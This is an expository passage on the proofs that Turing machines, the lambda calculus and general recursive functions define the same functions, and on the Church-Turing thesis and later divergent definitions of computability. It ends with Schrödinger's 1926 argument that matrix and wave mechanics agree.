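Its values are 320, 1,600, 8,000, 1,228,800, 245,760, 49,152 and 737,280, after which it stays the same. To get the answer, one searches for the least t at which the machine has stopped and reads w at that t. Here t is 6 and w is 14, or 2 + 4 + 8, so the tape has three 1s.

Only the search is not primitive recursive, as in Kleene's normal form theorem. For one of Turing's machines that run forever, one instead searches for the step at which the (n + 1)th 0 appears, then counts the 1s between that 0 and the 0 before it.

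#### Why Turing used lambda-K-definability

For the first part of the circle, Turing used the larger calculus that drops Church's rule about variables and so allows terms such as λxy.x, now usually called K. He called the functions definable in it *λ-K-definable* and thought it natural to prove that they are all computable.

This also covers Church's calculus, since every term that obeys his rule is a term of the larger calculus. It adds a step to the circle without extra work: lambda-definable functions are λ-K-definable, λ-K-definable functions are computable, computable functions are general recursive, and general recursive functions are lambda-definable. This gave Turing a new proof that the two calculi define the same functions.

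Some orders of reduction can run forever in the larger calculus, so a machine should either always reduce the leftmost function that has an argument or try every order, as in the 1936 appendix. To show that the answer is unique, Turing cited Church and Rosser's extension of their theorem to this calculus.

#### How complete the proof was

Turing did not try to prove formally that his machine for the lambda calculus worked. He explained that such a proof would need a formal definition of substitution, and that "the best form of such a definition is possibly in terms of machines" (quoted in Seiller 2026, *Mathematical Informatics*).

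Seiller also points out that the theorems do not quite fit together as Turing and Kleene stated them. In Turing's paper, a machine computes f by printing f(0) 1s, then a 0, then f(1) 1s, and so on. Kleene's translation represents each number by the numeral for the number after it, so 0 becomes the numeral 1. A function translated from one formalism to the next and back to the first therefore ends up in a different notation. The theorems also apply only to functions that have a value for every argument. If f(3) had no value, a machine printing the values in order would never reach f(4).

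Seiller does not doubt the equivalence, and these gaps are easy to close. If F is Kleene's term for f, and pred is the predecessor function, then λn.pred(F(succ n)) defines f on the ordinary numerals, which include zero. Giving the machine one argument at a time, as with the machine that adds 1, takes care of missing values, because the machine can then run forever on one argument without affecting the others.

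### Post's worker

Emil Post, a logician in New York, published a very similar definition in 1936 without having seen Turing's. He imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes, each of which is either empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark the present box, erase its mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the box is marked. A numbered list of directions says what to do. To add 1 to a row of strokes, starting at the left end, four directions are enough:

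1. If the box is marked, go to direction 2. Otherwise go to direction 3.
2. Move right and go to direction 1.
3. Mark the box and go to direction 4.
4. Stop.

Post's directions have the same role as Turing's states. Post expected his formulation to be equivalent to general recursiveness but did not prove it in that paper. Turing cited the formulation in 1937 as a similar definition, and in 1950 he described the machines as introduced by "Post and the author".

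The resemblance is not much of a coincidence, because Post and Turing both asked what people do when they follow a fixed method with written symbols. Post had been studying rules for rewriting strings of symbols since the early 1920s. Both men broke the work down until each step involved only one place and one symbol, and there are not many ways to describe steps that simple. In his 1936 paper, Turing imagined someone who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to carry on. The notes replace the person's "state of mind" and are very close to Post's numbered directions.

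### Complete and computer-checked proofs

Most textbooks state that the three definitions are equivalent but leave out the proof. García López says this is because the proof is "tedious and unreadable", and he set out to write a modern version with the details. His version has two problems. First, his machine for reducing lambda terms looks for a function applied to an argument, but he doesn't specify which one to take if there are several. He appeals to the Church-Rosser theorem, but that theorem does not ensure that every order of reduction finishes. Second, he describes a machine for renaming variables, but the reducing machine never uses it, so his instructions, followed literally, would turn (λxy.x)y into λy.y, the mistake that renaming is supposed to prevent. Both problems are easy to repair, and neither casts doubt on the equivalence.

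A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so it would not accept a proof with gaps of this kind. *A Mechanised Proof of the Time Invariance Thesis* (Forster, Kunze and colleagues, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, to prove that Turing machines and a version of the lambda calculus called L can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time. As a by-product, the proof gives a translation between the two halting problems, which turns any question about whether an L term finishes into a question about whether a Turing machine halts, with the same answer, and vice versa.

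L is the *weak call-by-value* calculus. "Call-by-value" means finishing the calculation of an argument before substituting it, and "weak" means never reducing anything inside a λ. This avoids both problems in García López's proof. The rules settle when to reduce an argument, and if the starting term has no free variables, neither does any argument, so no variable ever needs renaming. In his doctoral thesis, *Computability in Constructive Type Theory*, Forster calls L a "sweet spot" for programming in a model of computation.

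Sometimes it is easier to connect two formalisms through a third, as Turing did in 1937. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020) uses recursive functions to connect L to Minsky machines, which have a fixed number of counters instead of a tape.

Much of the work in these proofs comes from constructions that textbooks only sketch. Forster observes in an earlier thesis, *A Formal and Constructive Theory of Computation*, that a formal development requires programming these constructions and then verifying the programs. The doctoral thesis describes the simulations between models as a considerable engineering effort. For its undecidability proofs, Forster also had to find invariants that the literature had left out.

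An *invariant* is a condition that remains true at every step. The machine that adds 1 has a simple invariant. While it is in state a, squares 1 to n contain 1s, every other square is blank, and the machine is on one of the squares from 1 to n + 1. In state b, squares 1 to n + 1 contain 1s, and the machine is on one of the squares from 0 to n. This is clear from the table, but anyone writing a formal proof that the machine works for every n has to state the invariant and show that each instruction preserves it. A machine that substitutes one lambda term into another needs far more conditions, covering every mark it makes and every string it has partly copied.

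Renaming bound variables is the other main source of work. Most formal treatments of the lambda calculus avoid it by using *de Bruijn indices*, which replace each variable with the number of λs between it and the λ that binds it. Both λx.λy.x and λz.λy.z become λλ1, so terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables become identical.

Ciobâcă, Gratie and Rotariu (2026), in *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny*, kept variable names because textbooks use them. (Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker.) They first represented variables by strings of letters, but found no workable way to generate an unused name. They switched to numbers because they could always get an unused one by adding one to the largest so far. The number chosen still depends on which others must be avoided, so they had to prove that different choices lead to the same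 term apart from renaming.

When Ciobâcă and colleagues were proving the Church-Rosser theorem in Dafny, the lecture notes they followed used "=" between terms that were the same only up to renaming. Dafny has no built-in support for that relation, so they had to supply many small lemmas about it. They gave part of the work on the lambda calculus to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which was very effective on short, clearly stated lemmas but often wrote functions the project didn't need because it had not taken the rest of the code into account. They now have both Turing machines and the lambda calculus in Dafny, and they list the proof that the two are equivalent as future work.

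## What the agreement showed about computability, and where later definitions disagree

The equivalence proofs of 1936 and 1937 did not settle the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that the three definitions capture every function of whole numbers that anyone can calculate by a mechanical procedure. Boker and Dershowitz (2022) add "vice-versa" to their statement of the thesis, since whatever a Turing machine does should also count as a mechanical procedure. This converse is easy to justify, because a person with enough time and paper could follow the machine's table without insight. The original claim is harder to justify because it covers every procedure anyone might devise, and Gödel did not believe it at first.

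### Gödel's change of mind

Early in 1934, Church proposed that the calculable functions are the lambda-definable ones. Kleene tried to disprove this by listing the lambda-definable functions and, as in Richard's paradox, constructing a calculable function missing from the list. He soon realised that nobody could make the list, because there is no method for picking out the terms that give a value for every number. He became a supporter of the thesis "overnight".

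Gödel was harder to persuade. According to a letter Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935, Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied by offering to prove that lambda-definability included any definition Gödel might propose that seemed even partially satisfactory. Gödel's own idea was to state the generally accepted properties of calculability as axioms and see what followed. In his Princeton lectures that spring he defined the general recursive functions, and Church and Kleene proved that these were lambda-definable. But Gödel told the logician Martin Davis in 1965 that at the time of the lectures he was "not at all convinced" that his own definition covered all possible recursions.

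When Church announced his thesis in April 1935, he stated it for recursive functions. Sieg (1997), in *Step by Recursive Step*, used Church's letters to Bernays to investigate why he had waited a year and changed the wording. Sieg calls his answers tentative, but offers "Why Church needed Gödel's recursiveness for his Thesis" as an alternative title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Church points out that the reason for the change cannot have been purely mathematical, because Church noted in his paper that the results could be stated in the lambda calculus alone with little change. According to the article, Church was probably responding to Gödel's doubts. That would make sense, because someone who distrusted the lambda calculus might still accept recursive equations, and by then Church could prove that the choice made no difference.

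Church presented the identification as a definition. Post objected in 1936 that this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification" and called the identification a "working hypothesis" instead. In Post's view, every new method of calculation tests the hypothesis and could refute it.

Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's paper, and he later called Turing's analysis "most satisfactory". According to Kleene, Davis thought in 1979 that Kleene's normal form theorem, and the equivalence of Gödel's definition with Kleene's version of it, had combined with Turing's arguments to convince Gödel. If Davis was right, the agreement between definitions helped persuade Gödel.

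In 1946 Gödel said computability was remarkable because it had the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that did not depend on the choice of formal system. Provability does depend on that choice, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any suitable consistent system leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a stronger system.

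Computability does not behave in the same way, although the primitive recursive functions do. They can be listed mechanically as f₁, f₂, f₃, …, and fₙ(n) + 1 is then a computable function that is not on the list. Turing machines can also be listed, but some of them never give an answer for some inputs. Suppose that machine number k on the list takes n, runs the nth machine on n, and adds 1 to the result. Given the input k, it would have to output one more than its own output, so it runs forever, and there is no contradiction. Removing all the machines that sometimes run forever would bring the contradiction back, but no machine can identify them.

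### The argument from agreement

Church argued in 1936 that the equivalence of two "widely different" and "equally natural" definitions was a reason to think they were general enough. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, later called this the "argument by confluence". The argument now looks stronger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Jack Copeland lists Post's rules for rewriting strings, Markov's algorithms and register machines among the later definitions that pick out the same functions.

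In 1965 Georg Kreisel questioned whether the agreement was good evidence, asking "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" If several definitions are equivalent, then either all of them capture calculability or none does, and the proofs of equivalence do not show which. Elliott Mendelson made the same point more mildly in 1990, writing that the definitions might all describe a concept related to calculability but not identical with it.

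This is a real possibility, because natural definitions have agreed on classes that are too small. In 1967, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a programming language in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. They proved that programs in this language compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. A logician who had only these two definitions could have made Church's argument for them, but the conclusion would have been false, because Ackermann's function is computable and not primitive recursive.

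It also matters how independently people arrived at the definitions. Turing, in Cambridge, did not know about the work at Princeton. But Church and Kleene worked together, Gödel lectured to the same circle, and Kleene describes Post's paper as independent of Turing's work but not of Princeton's. Most later definitions came from people who already knew which class of functions their definitions should produce.

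There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement. The method for translating lambda terms into recursive functions works for any formalism in which a recursive function can check each step. The twentieth such formalism to agree is therefore much weaker evidence than the second was.

Church tried to turn this fact into an argument for the thesis. He reasoned that if a function F is calculable, then for every m there should be a proof, in some system of logic, of an equation F(m) = n. If the rules of the system are recursive, one can search recursively through all its proofs until such an equation appears, so F is recursive. Sieg has called the assumption that the rules are recursive the "stumbling block" of the argument, and Gandy explained that it matters because someone might invent a new kind of proof whose individual steps are not recursive.

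Church knew about this objection and thought the possibility remote. When the Polish logician Józef Pepis claimed that some calculable functions are not recursive, Church answered that no known system of logic could prove all the values of such a function, assuming the system was consistent in a slightly strengthened sense. Finding such a function would therefore mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". This is a good reason to doubt Pepis's claim, but it doesn't rule out the discovery.

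### Turing's analysis of the human calculator

Turing's 1936 paper contains an argument that does not rely on agreement between definitions at all. He asked what a person who calculates with pencil and paper can do in one step, and arrived at roughly these conditions:

- The person uses finitely many different symbols and writes each one in its own square.
- There is a limit, B, on how many squares the person can take in at a glance.
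- When the person looks elsewhere, the new squares are within some fixed distance, L, of the old ones.
- The person changes at most one symbol at a time.
- The person has finitely many relevant states of mind, and the present state together with the symbols in view determines what happens next.

Turing limited the number of symbols because, if there were infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart. To justify the limit on how much one can see at once, he remarked that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

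Suppose someone sees five squares at once, each either blank or containing a digit. There are 11⁵, or 161,051, possible views. A table with a row for every combination of a view and a state of mind is long but finite, so a machine could follow it. An ordinary Turing machine reads only one square at a time, but it can visit the five squares in turn and use its states to record what was in them. It can make a long jump as a series of single moves.

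Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of a theorem that anyone who meets the conditions can be replaced by a Turing machine. The remaining doubts are about the conditions. Turing assumed that a calculation on a two-dimensional sheet could be moved onto a tape, and Gandy complained that this is not totally obvious. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. This threatens the thesis less than it first appears to, because the thesis concerns procedures that need no insight, and a person who has new ideas halfway through a calculation is no longer following a fixed procedure.

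Others have turned the conditions into axioms. Gandy did this in 1980 for machines, including those that change any number of symbols at once, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate every device that satisfies his axioms. Sieg did it in 2008 for human calculators. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland objects that such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe calculability correctly. Turing would probably have agreed, since he thought all arguments for his thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

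Even so, Turing's argument answers Kreisel better than equivalence proofs could, because it gives a reason to think that nothing is missing. The equivalence proofs are then useful as a check on that argument. A single reduction in the lambda calculus can copy a long expression into many places, which is very different from a Turing machine changing one symbol in one square. If Turing had overlooked some basic operation on symbols, a formalism this different might have exposed the mistake.

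### Functions of real numbers

Turing's conditions are about written symbols. They suit whole numbers because anyone can write a whole number completely and a mechanical procedure can convert one ordinary notation into another. Most real numbers can't be written completely because their decimals are endless and follow no rule. Turing planned a paper on computable functions of a real variable but never wrote it, and later mathematicians developed two definitions of these functions that disagree.

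In *computable analysis*, a machine receives better and better approximations to a number x. It computes a function f if it can approximate f(x) to any requested accuracy after reading finitely many of them.

The exponential function is computable in this sense. It is the sum of the series

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want eˣ to within 0.001. The machine reads a decimal q in the same range that is within 0.0001 of x. Replacing x by q changes the exponential by less than 0.0003, because the slope of eˣ in this range is less than 3. The machine then adds the terms of the exponential series for q up to q⁶/6!. The terms it leaves out come to less than 3/7!, or about 0.0006, so the total error is below 0.001.

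But no such machine can test whether x = 0. If one could, then given the approximations 0, 0, 0, …, it would have to answer "yes" after reading finitely many of them, say when they determine x to within 10⁻²⁰. The number 10⁻²¹ could have produced the same approximations, so the machine would wrongly answer "yes" for that number too. By the same reasoning, every function computable in this sense is continuous.

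Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a different model in 1989. Their machine stores real numbers exactly. In one step it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two of them, or test whether a number is zero or positive. Testing whether x = 0 therefore takes a single instruction, but the machine cannot compute the exponential. The proof goes like this:

1. Before it stops, the machine makes finitely many tests and does finitely many pieces of arithmetic. For all inputs that lead to the same series of steps, the output is a single formula p(x)/q(x), where p and q are polynomials.
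2. One can number all the finite series of steps as 1, 2, 3, …, but one cannot number the real numbers in this way. If the machine computed eˣ for every x, infinitely many inputs would therefore share a formula.
3. For all those inputs, q(x)eˣ − p(x) would be zero. Differentiating this expression often enough removes p and leaves a nonzero polynomial times eˣ, which has only finitely many zeros.
4. Between any two zeros of a function there is a zero of its derivative. So the original expression has only finitely many zeros too, which contradicts step 2.

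Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an answer. The Blum, Shub and Smale machine could add up the same seven terms if we asked only for an approximation. The test for zero is a deeper difference, because the other machine can't perform it however much of the input it reads.

The exact model can even compute functions of whole numbers that no Turing machine can, because its programs can contain any real number as a constant. Take a constant whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it does not. A program could read off the digits by repeated doubling and comparison, and so solve the halting problem. If programs can use only rational numbers as constants, the model computes just the Turing-computable functions of whole numbers.

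Turing's first condition rules out exact real numbers as symbols, because there are infinitely many of them. His argument therefore favours computable analysis as an account of what a person could calculate. Blum, Shub and Smale instead wanted a theory for numerical analysts, who usually describe their algorithms as if arithmetic were exact. Euclid's constructions, which also work with exact lengths, are an old precedent for this. Avigad and Brattka (2012) begin *Computability and analysis* with the "problems" in Euclid's *Elements*, each of which asserts that some construction is possible.

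Even within computable analysis, whether a function is computable can depend on how real numbers are written. Suppose a machine must read x and write 3x, both as ordinary decimals. As long as the digits it has read are 0.3333…, it cannot safely start with "0.", because the next digit of x might be a 4, which would make 3x greater than 1, or with "1.", because the next digit might be a 2, which would make 3x less than 1. Approximating the numbers by fractions avoids the problem. Turing met a related difficulty in his paper, and in a 1937 correction he replaced binary expansions with overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

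### Functions that take functions as inputs

A function can also take another function as input. For example, F(f) = f(f(0) + 1) takes a function f on the whole numbers and returns a number. Logicians assign whole numbers *type* 0, functions like f type 1, functions like F type 2, and functions that take F as input type 3.

Turner (2006) writes in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that part of the beauty of lambda-definability is that it covers the computable functions of every finite type. Whether it does depends on what "computable" means for such functions, and by 1959 there were already two definitions.

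Kleene used nine schemes to extend the rules for recursive functions to all finite types. One scheme lets a calculation define a function g and then get F(g) in one step, as if from an oracle, but only if the calculation gives a value of g for every number.

Kleene and Kreisel also developed the theory of *continuous functionals*, in which finitely many values of f must determine F(f). A table can describe such an F. For each finite list of values f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1), the table contains either the answer or an entry meaning that more values are needed. F is computable if a machine can produce its table. A machine for a type 3 function receives the table of F as its input.

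The definitions agree for functions of type 2. A calculation by Kleene's schemes uses only finitely many values of the input function f, so one can make a table from it. Conversely, given a table, one can calculate the result by looking up longer and longer lists of f's values until the table gives an answer.

They first disagree at type 3, and the standard example is the *fan functional*. It concerns functions f whose values are all 0 or 1. A continuous F may need more values of some of these functions than of others, but there is always a single n such that the first n values are enough for every f. The fan functional takes F and returns the least such n. For F(f) = f(f(0) + 1) it returns 3, because F uses f(0) and then either f(1) or f(2).

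A machine that has the table of F can calculate this. It tries n = 0, 1, 2, … until all 2ⁿ lists of length n have settled answers. It then compares those answers to determine whether a smaller n would have been enough.

William Tait proved that Kleene's schemes cannot define the fan functional. One way to see why uses the kind of self-reference that Church had used in 1936:

1. Number all programs from 0. Call a list of n 0s and 1s *open* if, for every i below n, program i has not output the list's entry at place i within n steps of starting on the input i.
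2. There are open lists of every length, because each program can rule out at most one of the two values at its place. But if program k computes f, it eventually outputs f(k) on the input k, and from then on the lists of f's values are no longer open.
3. Let Fₙ(f) be 1 if the first n values of f form an open list, and 0 otherwise. For large n, some lists of length n are open and some are not, so the fan functional must return at least 1 for Fₙ. For the function Z that always returns 0, it must return 0.
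4. Suppose that a calculation by Kleene's schemes returns 0 for Z. It consults Z only about computable functions g, since Z's answers are always 0 and a program can supply them. By step 2, some initial list of g's values is not open, so Fₙ(g) is also 0 once n is large enough.
5. Working up from the simplest parts of the calculation, one finds that replacing Z by Fₙ leaves the result unchanged when n is large. The calculation therefore returns 0 for Fₙ as well, which is wrong.

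The open lists also cause a problem for a definition that allows only computable functions as inputs. Let F(f) be the length of the shortest initial list of f's values that is not open. F has a value for every computable f, but these values have no upper limit, because there are open lists of every length. No single n is enough for all f, so the fan functional has no value to return for F.

PCF, a lambda calculus with types and unrestricted recursion, can define every computable continuous functional. Ulrich Berger programmed the fan functional in PCF in 1990, and Dag Normann proved the general result in 2000. A PCF program can pass F a function g before working out g's values, and then compute only the few that F needs, whereas Kleene's scheme requires all the values of g first.

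So Turner's remark holds for one important meaning of "computable". John Longley and Normann, in *Higher-Order Computability* (2015), treat it as one of several competing meanings at higher types, some of which also have several equivalent definitions. People who disagree about these meanings can agree on what a mechanical step is but differ over which functions count as inputs and what information a calculation can obtain about them, which is never in question for whole numbers.

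### When a reduction counts as one step

Even for whole numbers, agreement on what is computable did not settle how to measure speed. The number of reductions is a reasonable measure of time in the lambda calculus only if a Turing machine can simulate n reductions in time polynomial in n and the length of the starting term.

At first sight it cannot. Consider these terms:

t₁ = λx.λy.y x x

t₂ = λx.t₁(λy.y x x)

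t₃ = λx.t₂(λy.y x x)

and so on. Let I be the identity function. The first reduction of t₂ I gives t₁(λy.y I I), and the second gives a term with four copies of I. In general, tₙ I reaches its normal form in n reductions, and the result contains 2ⁿ copies of I. For n = 40 the starting term has a few hundred symbols and the result has more than a trillion. A Turing machine would need over a trillion steps just to write it down.

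Dal Lago and Martini solved this in 2005 by counting more steps for a reduction that makes the term longer. Counting every reduction as one step requires a way to avoid writing the copies out. Turner describes how Christopher Wadsworth did this in 1971 for programming languages. Wadsworth's method keeps one copy of the argument and puts pointers to it wherever the variable occurred. The result of t₄₀ I then takes only forty short definitions, each referring twice to the one before.

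Pointers create a new difficulty. When a term applies a function stored behind a pointer, the machine has to unpack the pointer to carry out the next reduction. Unpacking every pointer ends up writing out the whole term, but unpacking none may miss reductions. In *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed*, Accattoli and Dal Lago unpack a pointer only when this helps produce a reduction. They had to prove that the number of unpackings stays polynomial in the number of reductions, and that the machine can identify the useful ones without expanding the term.

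The proof depends on the order of reduction. If the machine always takes the leftmost-outermost reduction, every piece it copies is part of the original term, so no copied piece is larger than that term. *Linear Depth Increase of Lambda Terms along Leftmost-Outermost Beta-Reduction* (2016) shows that this order also limits how fast terms get deeper. If the starting term has depth d, meaning its parts are nested at most d levels deep, each reduction adds at most d levels. The terms in the example double in size at every reduction but get only slightly deeper.

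The result of such a calculation is still compressed, but a machine can check in polynomial time whether two compressed terms represent the same term, without unpacking them. If learning anything about the result required unpacking it, the reduction count would leave out that work. In the other direction, lambda terms can simulate T steps of a Turing machine with a number of reductions proportional to T. The same problems are therefore solvable in polynomial time whether we count leftmost-outermost reductions or Turing machine steps.

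More recent work has extended this to other orders of reduction and to memory. In 2021 Accattoli, Andrea Condoluci and Claudio Sacerdoti Coen proved that counting reductions is also reasonable for a form of call-by-value that reduces inside functions. Memory has been harder. The 2019 result for weak call-by-value measures memory by the size of the largest term, and the input is part of the term, so this measure cannot describe a program that needs much less memory than its input takes up. For example, a Turing machine with a separate input tape needs a counter of only about twenty binary digits to count the 1s in a string of a million digits.

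In 2022, Accattoli, Dal Lago and Gabriele Vanoni found a measure that can describe such programs. It is the memory used by a specially designed machine for evaluating lambda terms. The machine omits much of the sharing that saves time, because sharing requires pointers, which also take up memory.

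## Schrödinger's 1926 argument that matrix and wave mechanics agree

In March 1926 Schrödinger argued that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are mathematically equivalent. Both theories were less than a year old and still changing, and he extended wave mechanics twice in the course of the argument. The logicians who compared definitions of computability, by contrast, worked with complete definitions and did not have to add to them. Textbooks and histories have credited Schrödinger with a proof ever since. He did show that solutions of the wave equation can be turned into matrices that obey the rules of matrix mechanics. He left open whether one can always get back from the matrices to the waves, and historians disagree about whether he was seriously trying to settle that question.

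### The two theories in March 1926

Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, reconstructed the postulates of both theories from the papers written by then. For one particle moving along a line, matrix mechanics comes to this:

1. Position and momentum are infinite square tables of complex numbers, Q and P. The entry Qₘₙ belongs to the transition between the atom's mth and nth energy levels, and it vibrates at the frequency νₘₙ of the light that the atom emits or absorbs in that transition. Qₙₘ is the complex conjugate of Qₘₙ, and likewise for P.
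2. PQ − QP = (h/2πi)1, where h is Planck's constant and 1 is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This is the commutation relation.
3. Every other physical quantity is a polynomial in P and Q. The order of the factors matters, so QPQ and Q²P are different quantities.
4. The energy H is a polynomial of this kind, and its table is diagonal. The numbers on the diagonal, E₁, E₂, …, are the only possible energies.
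5. hνₘₙ = Eₘ − Eₙ, as in Bohr's atom of 1913.
6. P and Q change over time according to Hamilton's equations of classical mechanics, rewritten for matrices.
7. The intensity of the light depends on |Qₘₙ|², the squared size of the entry for that transition.

The matrices P and Q have to be infinite. If they were finite, the diagonals of PQ and QP would have the same sum, so the diagonal of PQ − QP would add up to zero, but the commutation relation requires every entry on that diagonal to be h/2πi. Born and Jordan had also begun to represent the electric and magnetic fields as matrices.

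Wave mechanics had fewer postulates:

1. A function ψ(q) describes the electron. If m is its mass and V(q) its potential energy, ψ satisfies −(h²/8π²m)ψ″ + V(q)ψ = Eψ. Solutions that stay finite everywhere exist only for certain values of E, and these are the possible energies.
2. Bohr's frequency condition holds, as in matrix mechanics.
3. The electron is a cloud of charge whose density depends on ψ. (The formula e|ψ|² for the density, where e is the electron's charge, dates from June, but Schrödinger already had another.)

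Position and momentum are missing from this list because a wave occupies many places at once, and Schrödinger had not needed them. He also had no rule for the intensity of spectral lines.

*Schrödinger's Wave Mechanics* (2026) describes the letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld in which Schrödinger first reported his solutions for the oscillator, the rotator (a rotating body such as a simple molecule) and the hydrogen atom. Sommerfeld replied on 3 February that it was all "terribly interesting". Matrix mechanics had already given the same energies for these systems, although Pauli had needed an ingenious and laborious calculation for hydrogen. Little experimental evidence supported both theories, since by Muller's count the only measured spectrum they both accounted for was the four Balmer frequencies of hydrogen.

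### From waves to matrices

Take a list of functions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that is *orthonormal*, meaning that ∫φⱼφₖ dq is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the list is complete, so that every wave function is a sum of multiples of them. (I.e. ψ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …. If the functions are complex, φⱼ in the integrals becomes its complex conjugate.) An *operator* is a rule that turns one function into another, as differentiation does. Schrödinger assigned to each operator A the matrix with the entries

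Aⱼₖ = ∫ φⱼ (Aφₖ) dq

The entry Aⱼₖ is the coefficient of φⱼ in the expansion of the function Aφₖ = A₁ₖφ₁ + A₂ₖφ₂ + A₃ₖφ₃ + …, so the kth column of the matrix lists all the coefficients for Aφₖ.

The matrix of a sum of operators is the sum of their matrices, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. In the product AB, B acts on φₖ first and produces an amount Bₗₖ of each φₗ. A then turns each φₗ into an amount Aⱼₗ of each φⱼ. The total amount of φⱼ is therefore the sum of AⱼₗBₗₖ over all l, which is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices.

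Schrödinger now needed operators for position and momentum. For position he took multiplication by q, and for momentum (h/2πi) d/dq. The derivative of qφ is φ + qφ′, so

PQφ − QPφ = (h/2πi)(φ + qφ′ − qφ′) = (h/2πi)φ

The matrix of PQ − QP therefore has h/2πi on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. This is the commutation relation of matrix mechanics, which is the product rule of calculus written in terms of matrices.

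The argument so far works for any complete orthonormal list and doesn't depend on the atom. The energy does depend on the atom. Putting the two operators into the classical formula p²/2m + V(q) gives the operator H on the left-hand side of the wave equation. If each φₖ solves the wave equation, so that Hφₖ = Eₖφₖ, then Hⱼₖ is Eₖ∫φⱼφₖ dq, which is Eₖ on the diagonal and 0 off it. Conversely, if the matrix of H is diagonal, Hφₖ is a multiple of φₖ, so φₖ solves the wave equation. Finding a diagonal energy matrix is therefore the same problem as solving the wave equation.

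Matrices built from the same functions also satisfy the equations of motion. Because H is diagonal, the entries of HQ − QH are (Eₘ − Eₙ)Qₘₙ. By Bohr's condition this equals hνₘₙQₘₙ, as matrix mechanics requires for an entry that vibrates at the frequency νₘₙ. Matrices built from another orthonormal list would still obey the commutation relation, but they generally would not satisfy the equations of motion.

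### The harmonic oscillator in both theories

A mass m on a spring that classically vibrates at frequency ν shows the agreement in detail. With position X in units of √(h/4π²mν) and momentum P in the matching unit, the energy is H = ½hν(P² + X²) and the commutation relation is PX − XP = −i.

With matrices, the calculation runs as follows.

1. On a spring, the acceleration is −(2πν)² times the position. An entry that vibrates at νₘₙ has an acceleration of −(2πνₘₙ)² times itself. So either Xₘₙ is zero or νₘₙ is ν or −ν, which means that X connects only levels whose energies differ by hν.
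2. If no two levels have the same energy, each level has at most one neighbour at that distance above it and one below. Let aₙ be the squared size of the entry that connects level n with the one below, so that aₙ₊₁ belongs to the one above.
3. Momentum is mass times velocity, so each entry of P is i or −i times the corresponding entry of X. Putting this into the diagonal of PX − XP = −i gives aₙ₊₁ − aₙ = ½.
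4. Going down the levels, the squares shrink by ½ at a time. They cannot become negative, so there is a lowest level with nothing below it. Call it level 0. Then a₀ = 0 and aₙ = n/2.
5. The diagonal entries of H are hν(aₙ + aₙ₊₁), so Eₙ = (n + ½)hν.

In wave mechanics, the equation in the same units is −ψ″ + x²ψ = (2E/hν)ψ. Its solutions have the form f(x)e^(−x²/2), where f is a power series. The equation fixes each coefficient of f from the one two places earlier:

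cₖ₊₂ = cₖ (2k + 1 − 2E/hν) / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

If the series never ends, f grows roughly like e^(x²) and ψ becomes infinite far from the centre. The series ends only if 2E/hν is an odd number 2n + 1, so again E = (n + ½)hν. The older quantum theory had given whole multiples of hν. Schrödinger remarked in his second paper that his levels were exactly the same as Heisenberg's.

To get the position matrix from the waves, we need the first few solutions. With N = π^(−1/4), they are

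φ₀ = N e^(−x²/2)

φ₁ = N√2 x e^(−x²/2)

φ₂ = N(2x² − 1)e^(−x²/2) / √2

Multiplying φ₀ by x gives φ₁/√2, so X₁₀ is 1/√2, or about 0.707, and the other entries in that column are zero. Multiplying φ₁ by x gives φ₀/√2 + φ₂, so X₀₁ is 0.707 and X₂₁ is 1. The matrix begins like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0.707 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.225 |
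| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1.225 | 0 |

The squares of the nonzero entries are ½, 1 and 3/2, as in the matrix calculation. That calculation does not fix the phases of the entries, and neither does the wave equation, since −φ₁ solves it as well as φ₁ does. Because the other entries are zero, a charged oscillator emits or absorbs light only when it moves between neighbouring levels. It therefore emits light only at the frequency ν, as in classical physics.

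### How Schrödinger found the integral

Schrödinger's paper begins from the puzzle that two such different theories agree. Blum and Jähnert (2024), in *Quantum mechanics, radiation, and the equivalence proof*, found from his notebooks and letters that he reached the decisive integral while trying to calculate the brightness of spectral lines. Most histories have assumed instead that he solved the puzzle by recognising some known mathematics.

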